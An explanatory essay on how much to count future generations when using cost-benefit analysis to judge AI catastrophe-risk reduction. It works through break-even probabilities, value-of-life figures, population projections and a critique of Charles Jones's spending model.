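# How Much to Count Future Generations When Judging What AI Catastrophe Risk Is Worth Reducing

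## What is a break-even probability, and why does it depend on who is counted?

Governments routinely use cost-benefit analysis to work out whether measures that save lives, such as safer roads or cleaner air, are worth their cost. The method values lives in money so that officials can compare them with expenses. In recent years a few economists and philosophers have applied it to the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or people misusing them, could kill a large part of humanity or all of it.

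Nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, but uses 1% over the next two decades as his benchmark. We can make some progress without settling the matter by calculating a safety programme's break-even probability, which is how likely the catastrophe would have to be for the programme to be exactly worth its cost. Someone who accepts the valuation behind that figure should want the programme if they think the true chance is higher, but not if they think it is lower.

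Extinction is hard to value because it would kill everyone alive at the time and prevent future generations from existing. People disagree sharply about whether, and how much, that second loss should count.

### Where the formula comes from

Call the chance of catastrophe p, and let V stand for the dollar value of everything the catastrophe would destroy. The expected loss is p × V. A safety programme removes some share r of the probability, so the chance falls from p to p × (1 − r), and the expected loss falls by p × r × V. This reduction is the programme's expected benefit. It equals the cost C when p × r × V = C, which gives

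**break-even probability = C / (r × V)**

The break-even probability doubles if a programme costs twice as much, and halves if the programme works twice as well or if twice as much is at stake.

The only benefit this formula includes is a lower chance of one catastrophe, although Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that work against the worst disasters tends to prevent smaller ones as well. The only cost it includes is money, so it would need another term for a programme that held back useful technology.

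### What governments pay to prevent one death

Estimating V requires a money value for lives, and governments already use one. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the amount they put on preventing one expected death. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives an example on its *Mortality Risk Valuation* page. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to cut their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. The group would then expect one fewer death, and would pay $10 million in total for it. The $10 million is the sum of what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk, not the price of any particular person's life.

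Economists estimate these amounts from what people do or from what they say in surveys. For the first, they look at how much extra employers have to pay for dangerous work, such as servicing nuclear reactors, and at what buyers spend on smoke alarms or bicycle helmets. According to Shulman and Thornley, US agencies rely mainly on the wage evidence and European ones on surveys. EPA's official figure, $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, comes from 21 studies of wages and risk and 5 surveys. It applies to everybody regardless of age or income.

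Newer figures are roughly double that in today's money, partly because prices have risen and partly because richer people pay more for safety. The table accompanying the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a value of $14.2 million for 2025, compared with $9.1 million for 2012. Aaron Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (2026), written for the Department of Health and Human Services, gives a central value of $14.1 million and a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million.

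Agencies also convert the VSL into a value per life-year (one year lived by one person). The health department starts with a typical 40-year-old, who has 40.7 years left. It discounts later years by 3% a year, which reduces the 40.7 to 23.1, and divides the $14.1 million VSL by that to get about $611,000 per life-year. The economist W. Kip Viscusi's new labour-market estimates range from $600,000 to $800,000 at the same rate, according to an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026).

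Even the practice of valuing the lives of people alive today is less settled than the figures suggest. Agencies have relied on the VSL under administrations of both parties for decades, but The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* (2026) warns that the consensus is under strain. Since January 2026 EPA has put no dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, according to Mother Jones' *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries foul* (2026), a commentary hostile to the change. If V is zero, no probability, however high, can justify any spending. The Consumer Product Safety Commission for a time valued children's lives at twice the adult figure, but withdrew that guidance in a Federal Register notice (2026).

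### A programme that costs $9,000 a head

Take a programme that costs 1% of US gross domestic product (GDP) every year for ten years. Jones, in an interview with Dave Gilson (2026), puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year. GDP per person is about $86,000, so the bill comes to $860 per American per year, or about $9,000 over the decade with a little growth. Suppose the programme removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and value each life at $10 million, the round figure Jones uses. Cost and value are both per head, so the size of the population drops out:

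**9,000 / (0.1 × 10,000,000) = 0.009 = 0.9%**

We can check the sum in reverse. If the risk is 0.9%, removing a tenth of it lowers each person's chance of dying by 0.09 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,100. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $9,000 per person.

Spread over ten years, the same cut is about 1 in 11,000 a year, close to the 1 in 10,000 typical of VSL studies. So the example applies the VSL to risks of roughly the size economists have measured it for. By contrast, Jones multiplies $10 million by a 1% risk and gets $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Small wage premiums are weak evidence of what people would pay at that scale.

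The $10 million figure is on the low side by current standards. With the Transportation Department's $14.2 million, the break-even probability falls to 0.63%. Across the health department's range, it falls from 1.4% at the lowest value to 0.42% at the highest.

The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Shulman and Thornley use, puts the existential risk from AI at 10% over the next hundred years. (Ord defines an existential catastrophe as one that permanently destroys humanity's potential, which is slightly different from killing everyone.) If that risk were the same in every decade, it would be about 1.05% per decade, slightly above the 0.9% break-even. An even spread is a crude assumption, and Shulman and Thornley give reasons to doubt it. But Ord's well-known estimate is close enough to the break-even that a modest change in any input could put the risk below it.

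The shakiest input is the share of risk removed. Nobody has measured what any amount of spending does to the probability of an AI catastrophe, and the 0.9% holds only if a tenth is right. With the cost at $9,000 and the value of a life at $10 million, the break-even moves like this:

| Share of risk removed | Break-even, counting only people alive today |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 0.9% |
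| 25% | 0.36% |
| 50% | 0.18% |

Published estimates of how much policy could reduce catastrophe risk rest on judgment, not data. Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and claim that it would cut the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They think 0.5 points is the better estimate. They put the total risk for the decade at 1.85%, so these cuts would remove about 5% or 27% of it. To defend the lower figure, they imagine every world that fits the present evidence, weighted by how likely it is, and ask whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They find that plausible, and it may be, but they offer no data that would let a reader check it.

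Their package is also a poor guide to AI spending. It costs less than $400 billion, or about $1,200 per American, and they set aside only up to $10 billion of that for AI. Jones has no firm estimate of how effective spending would be, so he lets effectiveness vary at random across nearly the whole range from useless to completely effective.

### The multiplier, and the two ends of the range

So far V has covered only the living. To bring in future people, take the total value at stake with them included and divide it by the value at stake for people alive today. The result is the multiplier, M. The total at stake is then M × V, and the formula becomes

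**break-even probability = C / (r × M × V)**

which is the earlier figure divided by M. With a multiplier of 3, the 0.9% falls to 0.3%. (Jones gets a multiplier of 3 by adding a single future generation the size of the present one.) A person who put the risk at half a percent would turn the programme down on the first count and fund it on the second, without having changed their mind about AI at all.

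This form is useful because arguments about future people affect only M. Two people can disagree about how well safety spending works and still agree that counting the next generation divides the break-even probability by three. But if the true share of risk removed is 1% rather than 10%, every break-even figure is ten times too low, whoever is counted.

The multiplier applies in full only to a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and the survivors might rebuild. Many later generations would then be born anyway, so the right multiplier would be closer to 1. The example assumes extinction because the choice of whom to count matters most in that case.

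The break-even probability also depends on whether foreign lives count. The example assumes Americans pay and counts only American lives. But a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill some 8 billion people, about 24 times the US population. If Americans alone paid for the programme and valued foreign lives like their own, the break-even would drop below 0.04%, even without counting future people. The 0.9% figure fits a world where every country pays its share.

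At one end of the range, M is 1, which counts only people alive now and gives a break-even probability of 0.9%. This is a demanding test because it puts no value on anyone born later, but Shulman and Thornley argue that their cheaper package passes it. Using the lowest Transportation Department VSL, $7 million, they calculate that a 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk saves about 180,000 American lives in expectation. After they discount the benefit steeply because it arrives late, it is worth $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025, so the benefit to them is about $517 billion, against a cost of $400 billion.

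At the other end, every possible future person counts as much as anyone alive now. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that effects on the far future matter most in decisions today, and their case depends on how many future people there might be. The calculation in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper starts from the billion years or so before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. At ten billion lives a century, that makes 100 million billion lives. If there is only a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts so long, the expected number is still 100 trillion.

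Dividing 100 trillion by the 8 billion people alive today gives a multiplier of about 12,500, which lowers the break-even for the $9,000 programme from 0.9% to about 0.00007%, or 1 in 1.4 million. The 100 trillion is meant as a lower bound. Greaves and MacAskill think the number is larger if there is any real chance that people settle space or create digital minds. Someone certain that humanity would otherwise last the full billion years would use a multiplier a thousand times higher and get a break-even near 1 in 1.4 billion. That is practically zero, so almost any programme with some effect on the risk would pass. Shulman and Thornley think no democracy would accept this result as a basis for policy.

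That calculation values each future life at $10 million, the same as a present one, and this step deserves some suspicion. The $10 million comes from what living people will pay to lower their own risk of dying, and nobody can observe what a person who may never exist would pay to exist. Valuing present and future lives equally is therefore a moral judgment, even though it looks like an extension of the wage data. Counting only present people is also a moral judgment, because it values future lives at zero.

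Many positions lie between the two judgments, and the break-even probability falls a lot near the low end of that range. A multiplier of 10 lowers it to 0.09%, and that multiplier requires counting far fewer future people than a billion years' worth.

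## What changes if the next century, or the next few generations, is counted?

Many people who object to counting a billion years of future generations would still count their grandchildren. The smallest extension adds only people who join the population before the catastrophe. By Shulman and Thornley's count, these people account for about 20% of the American life-years at stake in 2035. Including them multiplies the life-years at stake by 1/0.8, or 1.25, and lowers the break-even probability of the $9,000 programme from 0.9% to 0.72%, while a larger change would require counting people further into the future.

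### A steady population and a hundred-year cut-off

In a population of constant size N where everyone lives to exactly 80 and every age is equally common, the average person is 40 and has 40 years left. The people now alive therefore have 40 × N life-years ahead of them.

A 100-year horizon can mean adding up every life-year lived before the cut-off, whoever lives it. With N people alive in each of the 100 years, that makes 100 × N life-years:

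**multiplier = 100 / 40 = 2.5, break-even = 0.9% / 2.5 = 0.36%**

It can also mean adding up the whole lives of everyone born before the cut-off, including the years they live after it. The population replaces itself every 80 years, so a century brings 1.25 × N births. At 80 years each, these people live 100 × N life-years, on top of the 40 × N that belong to people alive today:

**multiplier = 1 + 100 / 40 = 3.5, break-even = 0.9% / 3.5 = 0.26%**

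A girl born in year 99 adds one year to the life-year count and 80 years to the whole-life count. The life-year count fits better if the reason for the cut-off is that nobody can foresee the world a century from now. But if the reason is concern for the people born in that century, it makes little sense to leave out the rest of her life.

Both methods give a newborn twice the weight of the average living person, who has 40 years left, so Jones's multiplier is 3, not 2, when he adds one future generation the size of the present one. Counting each person equally, in line with EPA's practice of using the same VSL at every age, gives a multiplier of 2.25 (1 + 1.25) for the century and a break-even of 0.40%.

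The 40-year average is fairly accurate for a real population. Shulman and Thornley estimate the loss from a catastrophe in 2033 at about 14.6 billion American life-years. That is 44 years each for 330 million people, or 42 if the population has reached 350 million by then.

### "The next three generations"

Counting the next three generations probably means counting children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren. If parents are about 25 years older than their children, that covers 75 years of births. In the steady population, T years of births give a whole-life multiplier of 1 + T/40, so 75 years give a multiplier of about 2.9 and a break-even of 0.31%.

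In calculations like these, though, a generation often means a replacement generation: everyone born over a full 80-year lifetime, a group as large as the present population. Three of those take 240 years of births, so the multiplier is 1 + 240/40 = 7 and the break-even falls to 0.13%. Starting from 2026, the family reading covers births up to 2101 and the replacement reading covers births up to 2266. Anyone who uses the phrase in a survey or a policy paper should say how many years of births it covers, because the multiplier differs by a factor of about 2.4 between the two readings.

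| Who counts, in a steady population | Multiplier | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 1 | 0.9% |
| Living people plus a century of births, by heads | 2.25 | 0.40% |
| All life-years lived in the next 100 years | 2.5 | 0.36% |
| Whole lives, 75 years of births | 2.9 | 0.31% |
| Whole lives, 100 years of births | 3.5 | 0.26% |
| Whole lives, three replacement generations | 7 | 0.13% |

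### What falling fertility does to the sum

The real population is still growing, but demographers expect it to shrink later. *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), still the flagship projection on the United Nations' *Population Division* page, projects in its main scenario that the world will grow from 8.2 billion people in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then decline to 10.2 billion by 2100. Using the same projection, StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) gives 8.3 billion for July 2026, 9 billion by 2037 and 10 billion by 2058.

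If the world's population stays at 10.2 billion after 2100, the years from 2026 to 2126 add up to roughly 990 billion life-years. People alive today have more than 40 years left on average, because the world's population skews young. A rough estimate of 45 years gives them about 374 billion life-years. Counting everyone who lives during the century therefore multiplies the life-years by 990/374, or 2.65, and the break-even is 0.34%.

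Counting whole lives requires an estimate of future births. Sözcü's *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı*, a Turkish newspaper report, cites the UN projection of 132.5 million births in 2026, and the UN's regional shares imply about 125 million in 2054. If births fall evenly to that level and then stay there, 12.6 billion people will be born by 2126. If they live 77.4 years on average, the life expectancy the UN projects for 2054, they will live about 975 billion years in total. That gives a multiplier of 3.6 and a break-even of 0.25%.

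Both answers are close to those for the steady population, partly because two effects happen to roughly cancel. Population growth adds life-years to the future, and the youth of today's population adds life-years to the present.

Births may well be lower than the UN projects. Turkey recorded 895,374 in 2025, according to Sözcü, while the UN projects about 1,046,000 for 2026. China already has 9.6 million fewer people than the UN projected in 2024, according to *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand as global population could peak* (2026), a press release from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie. The UN also assumes that fertility will recover slightly in countries where women average fewer than two children, an assumption Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick do not make. They think world fertility has probably fallen below replacement this year, according to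 APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, a Russian news report on their study. On present trends, they expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056.

The UN's own low-birth scenario is similar. Wood Mackenzie reports that the population in that scenario peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100, though the firm does not expect the UN to lower its main projection that far. If the decline continued at the same pace, about 6 billion people would be alive in 2126, and the century would contain about 776 billion life-years. The whole-life count would also include the years those 6 billion people had left, perhaps 35 each because the population would be older.

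| Population path | Life-years before 2126 | Whole lives of everyone born before 2126 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady population | 2.5 (0.36%) | 3.5 (0.26%) |
| UN main projection | 2.65 (0.34%) | 3.6 (0.25%) |
| UN low-birth scenario | 2.1 (0.43%) | 2.6 (0.35%) |

A collapse in fertility therefore raises the break-even by about a tenth of a percentage point. Switching from counting whole lives to counting life-years has about the same effect. The effect of fertility is small partly because most population growth to mid-century, 79% according to the UN, will come from the large number of young people alive today, who will have children even if each has only a few.

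The differences between the entries in this table matter little for someone who accepts Jones's benchmark of a 1% risk over two decades. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% per decade, which is too low to justify the programme if only people alive today are counted, but high enough under every entry.

### Why stop at a century?

Some people justify a horizon of about a century by saying that it roughly matches how far family feeling extends. Many of us will know our grandchildren, and some will know our great-grandchildren, but hardly anyone has feelings about a particular person born in 2300. This seems right as a description of how people care. But affection fades gradually, which supports giving later generations gradually less weight, rather than full weight up to 2126 and none afterwards.

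If the family argument counts grandchildren because living people care about them, then the amount to add is whatever living people would pay for their sake, and there is no need to multiply life-years. Shulman and Thornley take this approach to projects whose benefits go mostly to the far future, such as refuges that could help civilisation recover. They think governments should fund these to the extent that present people are willing to pay. That amount could be much smaller or larger than 2.5 times the value of the living, and we can't tell which from the 100-year sum.

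Another reason is that forecasts get worse the further ahead they look. Even population, which the UN considers far more predictable than technology, is hard to project for a century. Ten years ago the UN gave a 30% chance that world population would peak before 2100. It now gives an 80% chance, and has cut its projection for 2100 by about 700 million people.

Extinction is an odd case for this argument because its long-run effect, that nobody would be alive, is easy to predict. The uncertain part is how long humanity would otherwise have lasted, which is a reason to weight later centuries by the chance that anyone is alive in them. This gives a much larger total than counting only the next century. Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's estimates into at least a 17% risk of global catastrophe per century from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Even on the very pessimistic assumptions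 that every such catastrophe caused extinction and that the risk never fell, humanity would last about 540 years on average. The multiplier would then be about 13 and the break-even about 0.07%, a fifth of the break-even under the 100-year cut-off.

The most practical defence of a fixed cut-off is that planners need some window and ought to use the same one for every project. For a bridge or a power station, any window that covers the structure's working life is harmless, because the decision affects little after that. With extinction, though, as many life-years are lost in the hundred years after the cut-off as in the hundred before it. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, similarly argues in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) that extinction differs from even a very large economic shock because it destroys all future welfare.

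The objection that any cut-off is arbitrary is serious. A baby born on the last day of 2126 would count in full and one born the next morning would count for nothing, though no fact about either child explains the difference. Defenders can reply that many useful lines are arbitrary. A country has to set some voting age, for example, and 17 or 19 would do about as well as 18. This reply works for small shifts. Moving the cut-off from 80 years to 120 raises the life-year multiplier from 2 to 3 and lowers the break-even from 0.45% to 0.30%, which is a minor change next to the doubt about how much risk a programme removes. But the reply fails for large shifts, because a 1,000-year cut-off gives a multiplier of 25 and a break-even of 0.036%, and the need to pick some cut-off is no reason to prefer 100 years to 1,000.

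### Horizons in use

Official projections don't all look a century ahead either. The UN's population projections stop at 2100, and climate projections often do too. That is 74 years away, and many children born this year will live past it. For 2100, the steady-population multiplier is about 1.85 and the break-even is 0.49%.

Economists who estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide look further ahead, because the gas stays in the air for centuries. The US government's 2010 estimates came from models run to the year 2300. A cut-off there gives a multiplier of nearly 7, about the same as three replacement generations. (The carbon estimates also discount later damage, so the last century counts for very little in them.)

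Rules for nuclear waste cover even longer periods. EPA first set a 10,000-year standard for the planned repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. A federal appeals court threw out that limit in 2004 because it did not follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, and EPA's 2008 rule covers a million years. Counting 10,000 years for the AI programme would give a multiplier of 250. Counting a million years would give a multiplier of 25,000 and a break-even of about 1 in 2.8 million.

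Applying the waste horizon directly to extinction would be a mistake, because a waste standard limits the harm that people today may do to whoever lives near the site later, without putting a money value on those later people existing, as the extinction calculation must. But officials set both the carbon and waste horizons by how long the damage lasts, and by that principle the horizon for extinction would have no end date.

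### Whom Posner and Matheny counted

Richard Posner, then a US appeals court judge, was one of the first to apply cost-benefit analysis to the end of humanity, in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He considered the risk of superintelligent machines attacking or enslaving people but set it aside because he believed it was decades of scientific advance away. He concentrated on asteroids, climate change, bioterrorism and a hypothetical particle-accelerator accident that would convert the Earth into an exotic form of matter. In *The Big One*, a review of the book, Parson (2007) was persuaded that these risks deserve more effort but judged the cost-benefit framework thin and unevenly applied.

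Posner's choice of whom to count shows this unevenness. In a talk that Reason covered, he priced a bioterrorist attack on the United States at $1 quadrillion. He counted only the victims, with 100 million deaths at $7 million each plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering. For the accelerator accident, a writer in The Harvard Crimson cited the book's figure of 600 expected deaths. That figure is a 1-in-10-million chance of extinction multiplied by the about 6 billion people then alive, with no future people included.

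Posner did include future people when he priced extinction itself. According to a passage reproduced on the blog Afflictor, he multiplied the value of a life by an estimate of the Earth's future population and got $336 million billion. It is hard to tell from that total which people he counted. If "future population" means the number of people alive at some later date, say 12 billion (less than twice the 2004 population), he valued each life at $28 million. At $7 million per life, the total would cover 48 billion people, more than seven times the 2004 population. The same passage reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's complaint that Posner left out the value of unborn generations. That complaint makes sense only if Posner used the population at a single date.

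At the other extreme, Jason Matheny's 2007 estimate for asteroid defence counted humanity's whole expected future. He supposed that humanity would otherwise last about 1.6 million years with 10 billion people, and that a $20 billion system would halve a one-in-a-million chance of an extinction-level impact this century. On those assumptions, the system would save an expected 8 billion life-years at $2.50 each. Shulman and Thornley object to this kind of comparison because it counts benefits as a longtermist would, then measures them against spending thresholds from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

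We can test the shorter horizon by redoing Matheny's calculation with fewer people. If we count only the 100 years after an impact, the cost of his programme rises from $2.50 to $40,000 per life-year. If we count only the people alive when it hits, with 40 years left each, the cost rises to $100,000. Both figures are well below the health department's value of about $611,000 per life-year, so by that standard the system is worth building even if future generations count for nothing. By the $50,000 threshold that American medical researchers often cite, it is worth building if we count the next century, but not if we count only people alive at the time of impact. Shulman and Thornley think that threshold is badly out of date, and that inflation and growth since 1995 would put it above $100,000.

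## What happened when a published estimate added one future generation?

Posner and Matheny differed on almost every input, so comparing their totals can't show how much the choice of whom to count matters by itself. Jones's paper on AI is more useful here because he calculates how much a society should spend to reduce the risk if only living people count, then solves the same model again with one future generation added.

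### One decade, one risk

Jones imagines a typical person who stands for the whole population and makes one decision: how much income to give up over the next ten years to make AI safer. At the end of the decade there is a single chance that AI kills everyone. If it doesn't, people go on consuming their full income for the rest of their lives. The typical person chooses the spending x that makes this sum as large as possible:

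**u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V**

Here c is the income left for consumption during the decade, and u(c) is the satisfaction it brings. The chance of extinction after spending x on safety is δ(x). V is the value of life after the decade, and β discounts it by 1% a year because it comes later. An extra dollar for safety lowers the first part of the sum and raises the second, and spending is at its best level when these two changes are equal in size.

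Spending has diminishing returns. In the main case, spending can affect only half of the risk, and each full year of GDP that society spends halves what remains of that half. If the risk starts at 1%, spending one year's GDP lowers it to 0.75% and spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%, but no amount of spending lowers it below 0.5%.

Jones starts by valuing a life at $10 million, about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumed in 2023. He cuts this by a quarter because a 40-year-old will be 50 when the danger arrives, with 30 years left instead of 40. Discounting then reduces the value to about 122 years of consumption.

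He also varies the inputs at random across 10 million simulations, drawing each from a range in which every value is equally likely:

| Input | Main case | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Part of that share removed by one year's GDP | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
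| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

### Why one generation triples the stake

In the model, future people add an amount to V equal to their number times the value of each life. Jones adds one generation the size of the present population and gives each newborn twice the weight of a living 40-year-old, so the stake rises from V to V + 2V, or 3V. He considers this conservative because later people may well be richer and live longer.

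His published result seems to use a multiplier slightly larger than three. Solving his equation with the stake exactly tripled gives optimal spending of 27.4% of GDP, but he reports 29.5%, which fits a multiplier of 3.67. He probably cuts the living person's 180 years of consumption by a quarter, to 135, but counts the newborn's 360 in full, for a total of 495, or 3.67 times 135. This is reasonable, because a baby born after the danger has passed still has a whole life ahead.

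| | Only living people count | One future generation added |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal spending per year, main case | 15.8% of GDP | 29.5% of GDP |
| Extinction risk left after that spending | 0.67% | 0.56% |
| Average optimal spending across the simulations | 8.1% of GDP | 18.4% of GDP |
| Simulations in which spending nothing is best | 33.1% | 15.0% |
| Simulations in which at least 1% of GDP is best | 65.1% | 84.2% |

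Adding a generation has a larger effect than any other change Jones makes to the main case. Doubling the risk to 2%, by comparison, raises optimal spending only to 23.2%.

Optimal spending less than doubles even though the stake more than triples, because the cheapest reductions in risk come first. The first 15.8% of GDP removes a third of a percentage point of risk, and the next 13.7% removes another tenth of a point. Adding a future generation therefore affects the size of a safety budget less than it affects whether any budget is justified.

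When only living people are counted, the best choice is to spend nothing in about a third of the simulations. Counting one future generation as well more than halves that share. In this model, raising the top of the risk range from 2% to 10% while still counting only living people has nearly the same effect, lowering the share to 12.8% and raising average spending to 20.7%.

The percentages of simulations depend on the ranges Jones picked, so they aren't probabilities that spending is worthwhile. He ended a July 2025 talk by asking what evidence there is on the effectiveness of mitigation spending. His quick estimate of optimal spending shows how uncertain the inputs are. He gets 1.8% of GDP in the March draft by assuming a 1% risk and a weak response to spending, and the same figure in the July talk by assuming a 0.1% risk and a response ten times stronger.

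### The break-even risk in Jones's model

Jones doesn't report a break-even probability, but we can derive one from his condition for spending nothing. Because the first dollar is the most effective, no spending is worthwhile if the first dollar isn't. In the main case, the first dollar pays for itself when

**6.93 × 0.5 × risk × 122 = 1**

The 122 is the value of a life in years of consumption, and the 0.5 is the share of the risk that money can remove. The 6.93 measures how fast the first spending reduces the risk. It is ten years times 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, because each year's worth of GDP spent halves the removable risk. Solving for the break-even risk gives 1/423, or 0.24%. Tripling the stake lowers it to 0.08%.

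By these figures, counting only living people justifies spending by a wide margin at Jones's benchmark risk of 1%. Adding a future generation only makes the justified budget larger. Jones's main finding is that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios "even without placing any value on the welfare of future generations".

### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

This conclusion depends on a mismatch of units. In the main case, society spends 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about 1.6 years of GDP in total, to remove two thirds of the removable risk. But Jones calculates that removing all of it would be worth only 0.6 years of GDP, which is far less than the spending. Spread over ten years, 0.6 years of GDP is 6% a year, so optimal spending should be below that.

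The problem is that Jones measures income by the decade but the value of life by the year. When he calculates how well spending reduces risk, one unit of income is ten years of GDP, so spending a given share of it buys ten years' worth of safety work. When he values a life at 180, the unit is one year of consumption. Measured in decades of consumption, the same life is worth 18. The model therefore counts the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

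The error is easy to make, and neither of the two economists whose comments on the paper appear below mentions it. It affects all the model's results, but not the calculation in Jones's introduction, which spreads a willingness to pay of $100,000 per person over twenty years and correctly gets about 5% of GDP a year. Jones does not appear to have corrected the error. His slides from August 2025 use the same units and report the same simulation results, and the abstract of his 2025 chapter keeps the draft's conclusion. In January 2026, Gilson still reported an average of slightly more than 8% of GDP.

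The corrections below are therefore our own arithmetic, not Jones's. Charging for all ten years multiplies the break-even by ten, to 2.4% if only living people count and 0.8% with one generation added. (If we read the spending as a single payment out of one year's income, the cost is right but the effect is ten times too large, and the break-even comes out the same.)

Suppose society spends 1% of GDP a year for ten years, a tenth of a year's income in total. In the model, half of a 1% risk can be removed, and this spending removes 6.7% of that half, or 0.033 percentage points. At 122 years of consumption per life, that reduction is worth about 0.041 years of income to people alive today, or 41 cents for each dollar spent. Counting the next generation too triples the value at stake and raises the return to $1.23. At Jones's benchmark, then, adding one generation is enough to make the programme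 worth its cost.

The $9,000 programme from the first section costs the same share of GDP but has a break-even of 0.9% rather than 2.4%, mainly because we assumed it removes a tenth of the risk, while the same spending in Jones's model removes about a thirtieth.

The extra generation only narrowly makes the programme worthwhile at a 1% risk. Jones treats consumption and GDP as equal, but GDP per person is about $85,000 and consumption about $56,000. A programme that takes 1% of GDP out of consumption therefore costs about 50% more than the model assumes. Correcting for this raises the break-even risk to 3.6% without the extra generation and 1.2% with it, so at a 1% risk the programme falls just short in both cases.

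| | Only living people count | Stake tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's condition as published | 0.24% | 0.08% |
| All ten years of cost included | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| All ten years, with cost measured against GDP | 3.6% | 1.2% |

The assumption about effectiveness matters at least as much. If one year's GDP removed 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the 2.4% figure would fall to 1.0%. If it removed only 20%, the figure would be 7.3%, or about 2.4% with the extra generation.

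Correcting the units also changes the simulation results. Some spending is worthwhile in a given run exactly when the first dollar is, so we can estimate the new shares without solving for optimal spending. If only living people count, spending nothing is best in about 85% of runs, up from 33%. With the extra generation, the share is about 55%, up from 15%. With the original units, this method reproduces Jones's 33% and 15%. After the correction, adding the generation raises the share of runs that justify some spending from about 15% to about 45%.

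Jones's broader case still holds if the risk is higher than his benchmark. Dividing the stake by ten changes the equation in the same way as dividing the risk by ten, so the answer he published for a 0.5% risk, 8.3% of GDP a year, is the corrected answer for a 5% risk. Someone who accepts the 5% median from the survey of AI researchers can therefore justify large spending for living people alone. At a 1% risk, optimal spending is zero if only living people count and about 2.7% of GDP a year with the stake tripled. In August 2025 Jones said it was straightforward to justify spending about $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP. Under the corrected model, the benefit to living people alone justifies that amount only if the risk is above about 2.4%.

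### What the commentators objected to

In a comment published with Jones's chapter, the economist Judith Chevalier accepts his main message that society should invest much more in reducing the risk, but questions whether the VSL can measure the loss (Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*). To use the VSL, Jones has to assume that losing all of humanity is exactly as bad as the sum of losing each person separately. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York raised the same doubt in his slides for a July 2025 meeting where he discussed the paper (Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*).

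Jones's extra generation allows for the possibility that extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths. But Chevalier points out that people may regard it as less bad than that sum, so the multiplier could be below 1. She notes that American spending on asteroid defence implies a value per life about a tenth of Jones's. She also suggests that this spending may be low because the public has trouble judging very small probabilities, in which case it is weak evidence of how bad people think extinction would be.

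Chevalier's other main objection is that a country that makes AI safer protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing, so other governments have a reason to leave the spending to someone else. By contrast, someone who buys a smoke alarm protects their own household, and a government that pays for vaccines can give them to its own citizens first. Chevalier also worries that if the United States slowed its own AI development, poorer countries might respond by taking more risk. That would reduce the share of risk removed without changing what a life is worth, so the break-even would rise whether or not future people count.

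Both commentators doubt that the pandemic is a good guide. Jones motivates his paper by noting that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a death rate of around 0.3%. Lashkari replies that Covid's deaths were identifiable and the costs of fighting it were well defined, while AI risk is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. He suggests climate change as another comparison, a more predictable threat on which the United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP. Jones doesn't claim that the pandemic spending was the right amount.

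Lashkari also questions the risk estimates, listing several biases that could affect the survey of AI researchers, including overconfidence and question framing. He quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who complained that many of the questions took an existential-risk perspective. This objection matters more once the units are corrected. With the published break-even of 0.24%, a reader could cut the survey's 5% to 1% and still approve the spending for living people alone. With the corrected 2.4%, a reader who made the same cut would approve the spending only if the next generation also counted.

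Lashkari mentions one response to such uncertainty, which is to plan for the worst probability that seems credible. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. If a planner thinks the risk lies somewhere between 0.5% and 5%, acting on 5% would justify spending without any appeal to future people. But the planner is just as uncertain about whether spending works. If the worst credible case is a 5% risk that money can't reduce, planning for it gives no reason to spend. Ambiguity aversion can therefore justify spending without the extra generation only if the planner is fairly confident that safety work is effective.

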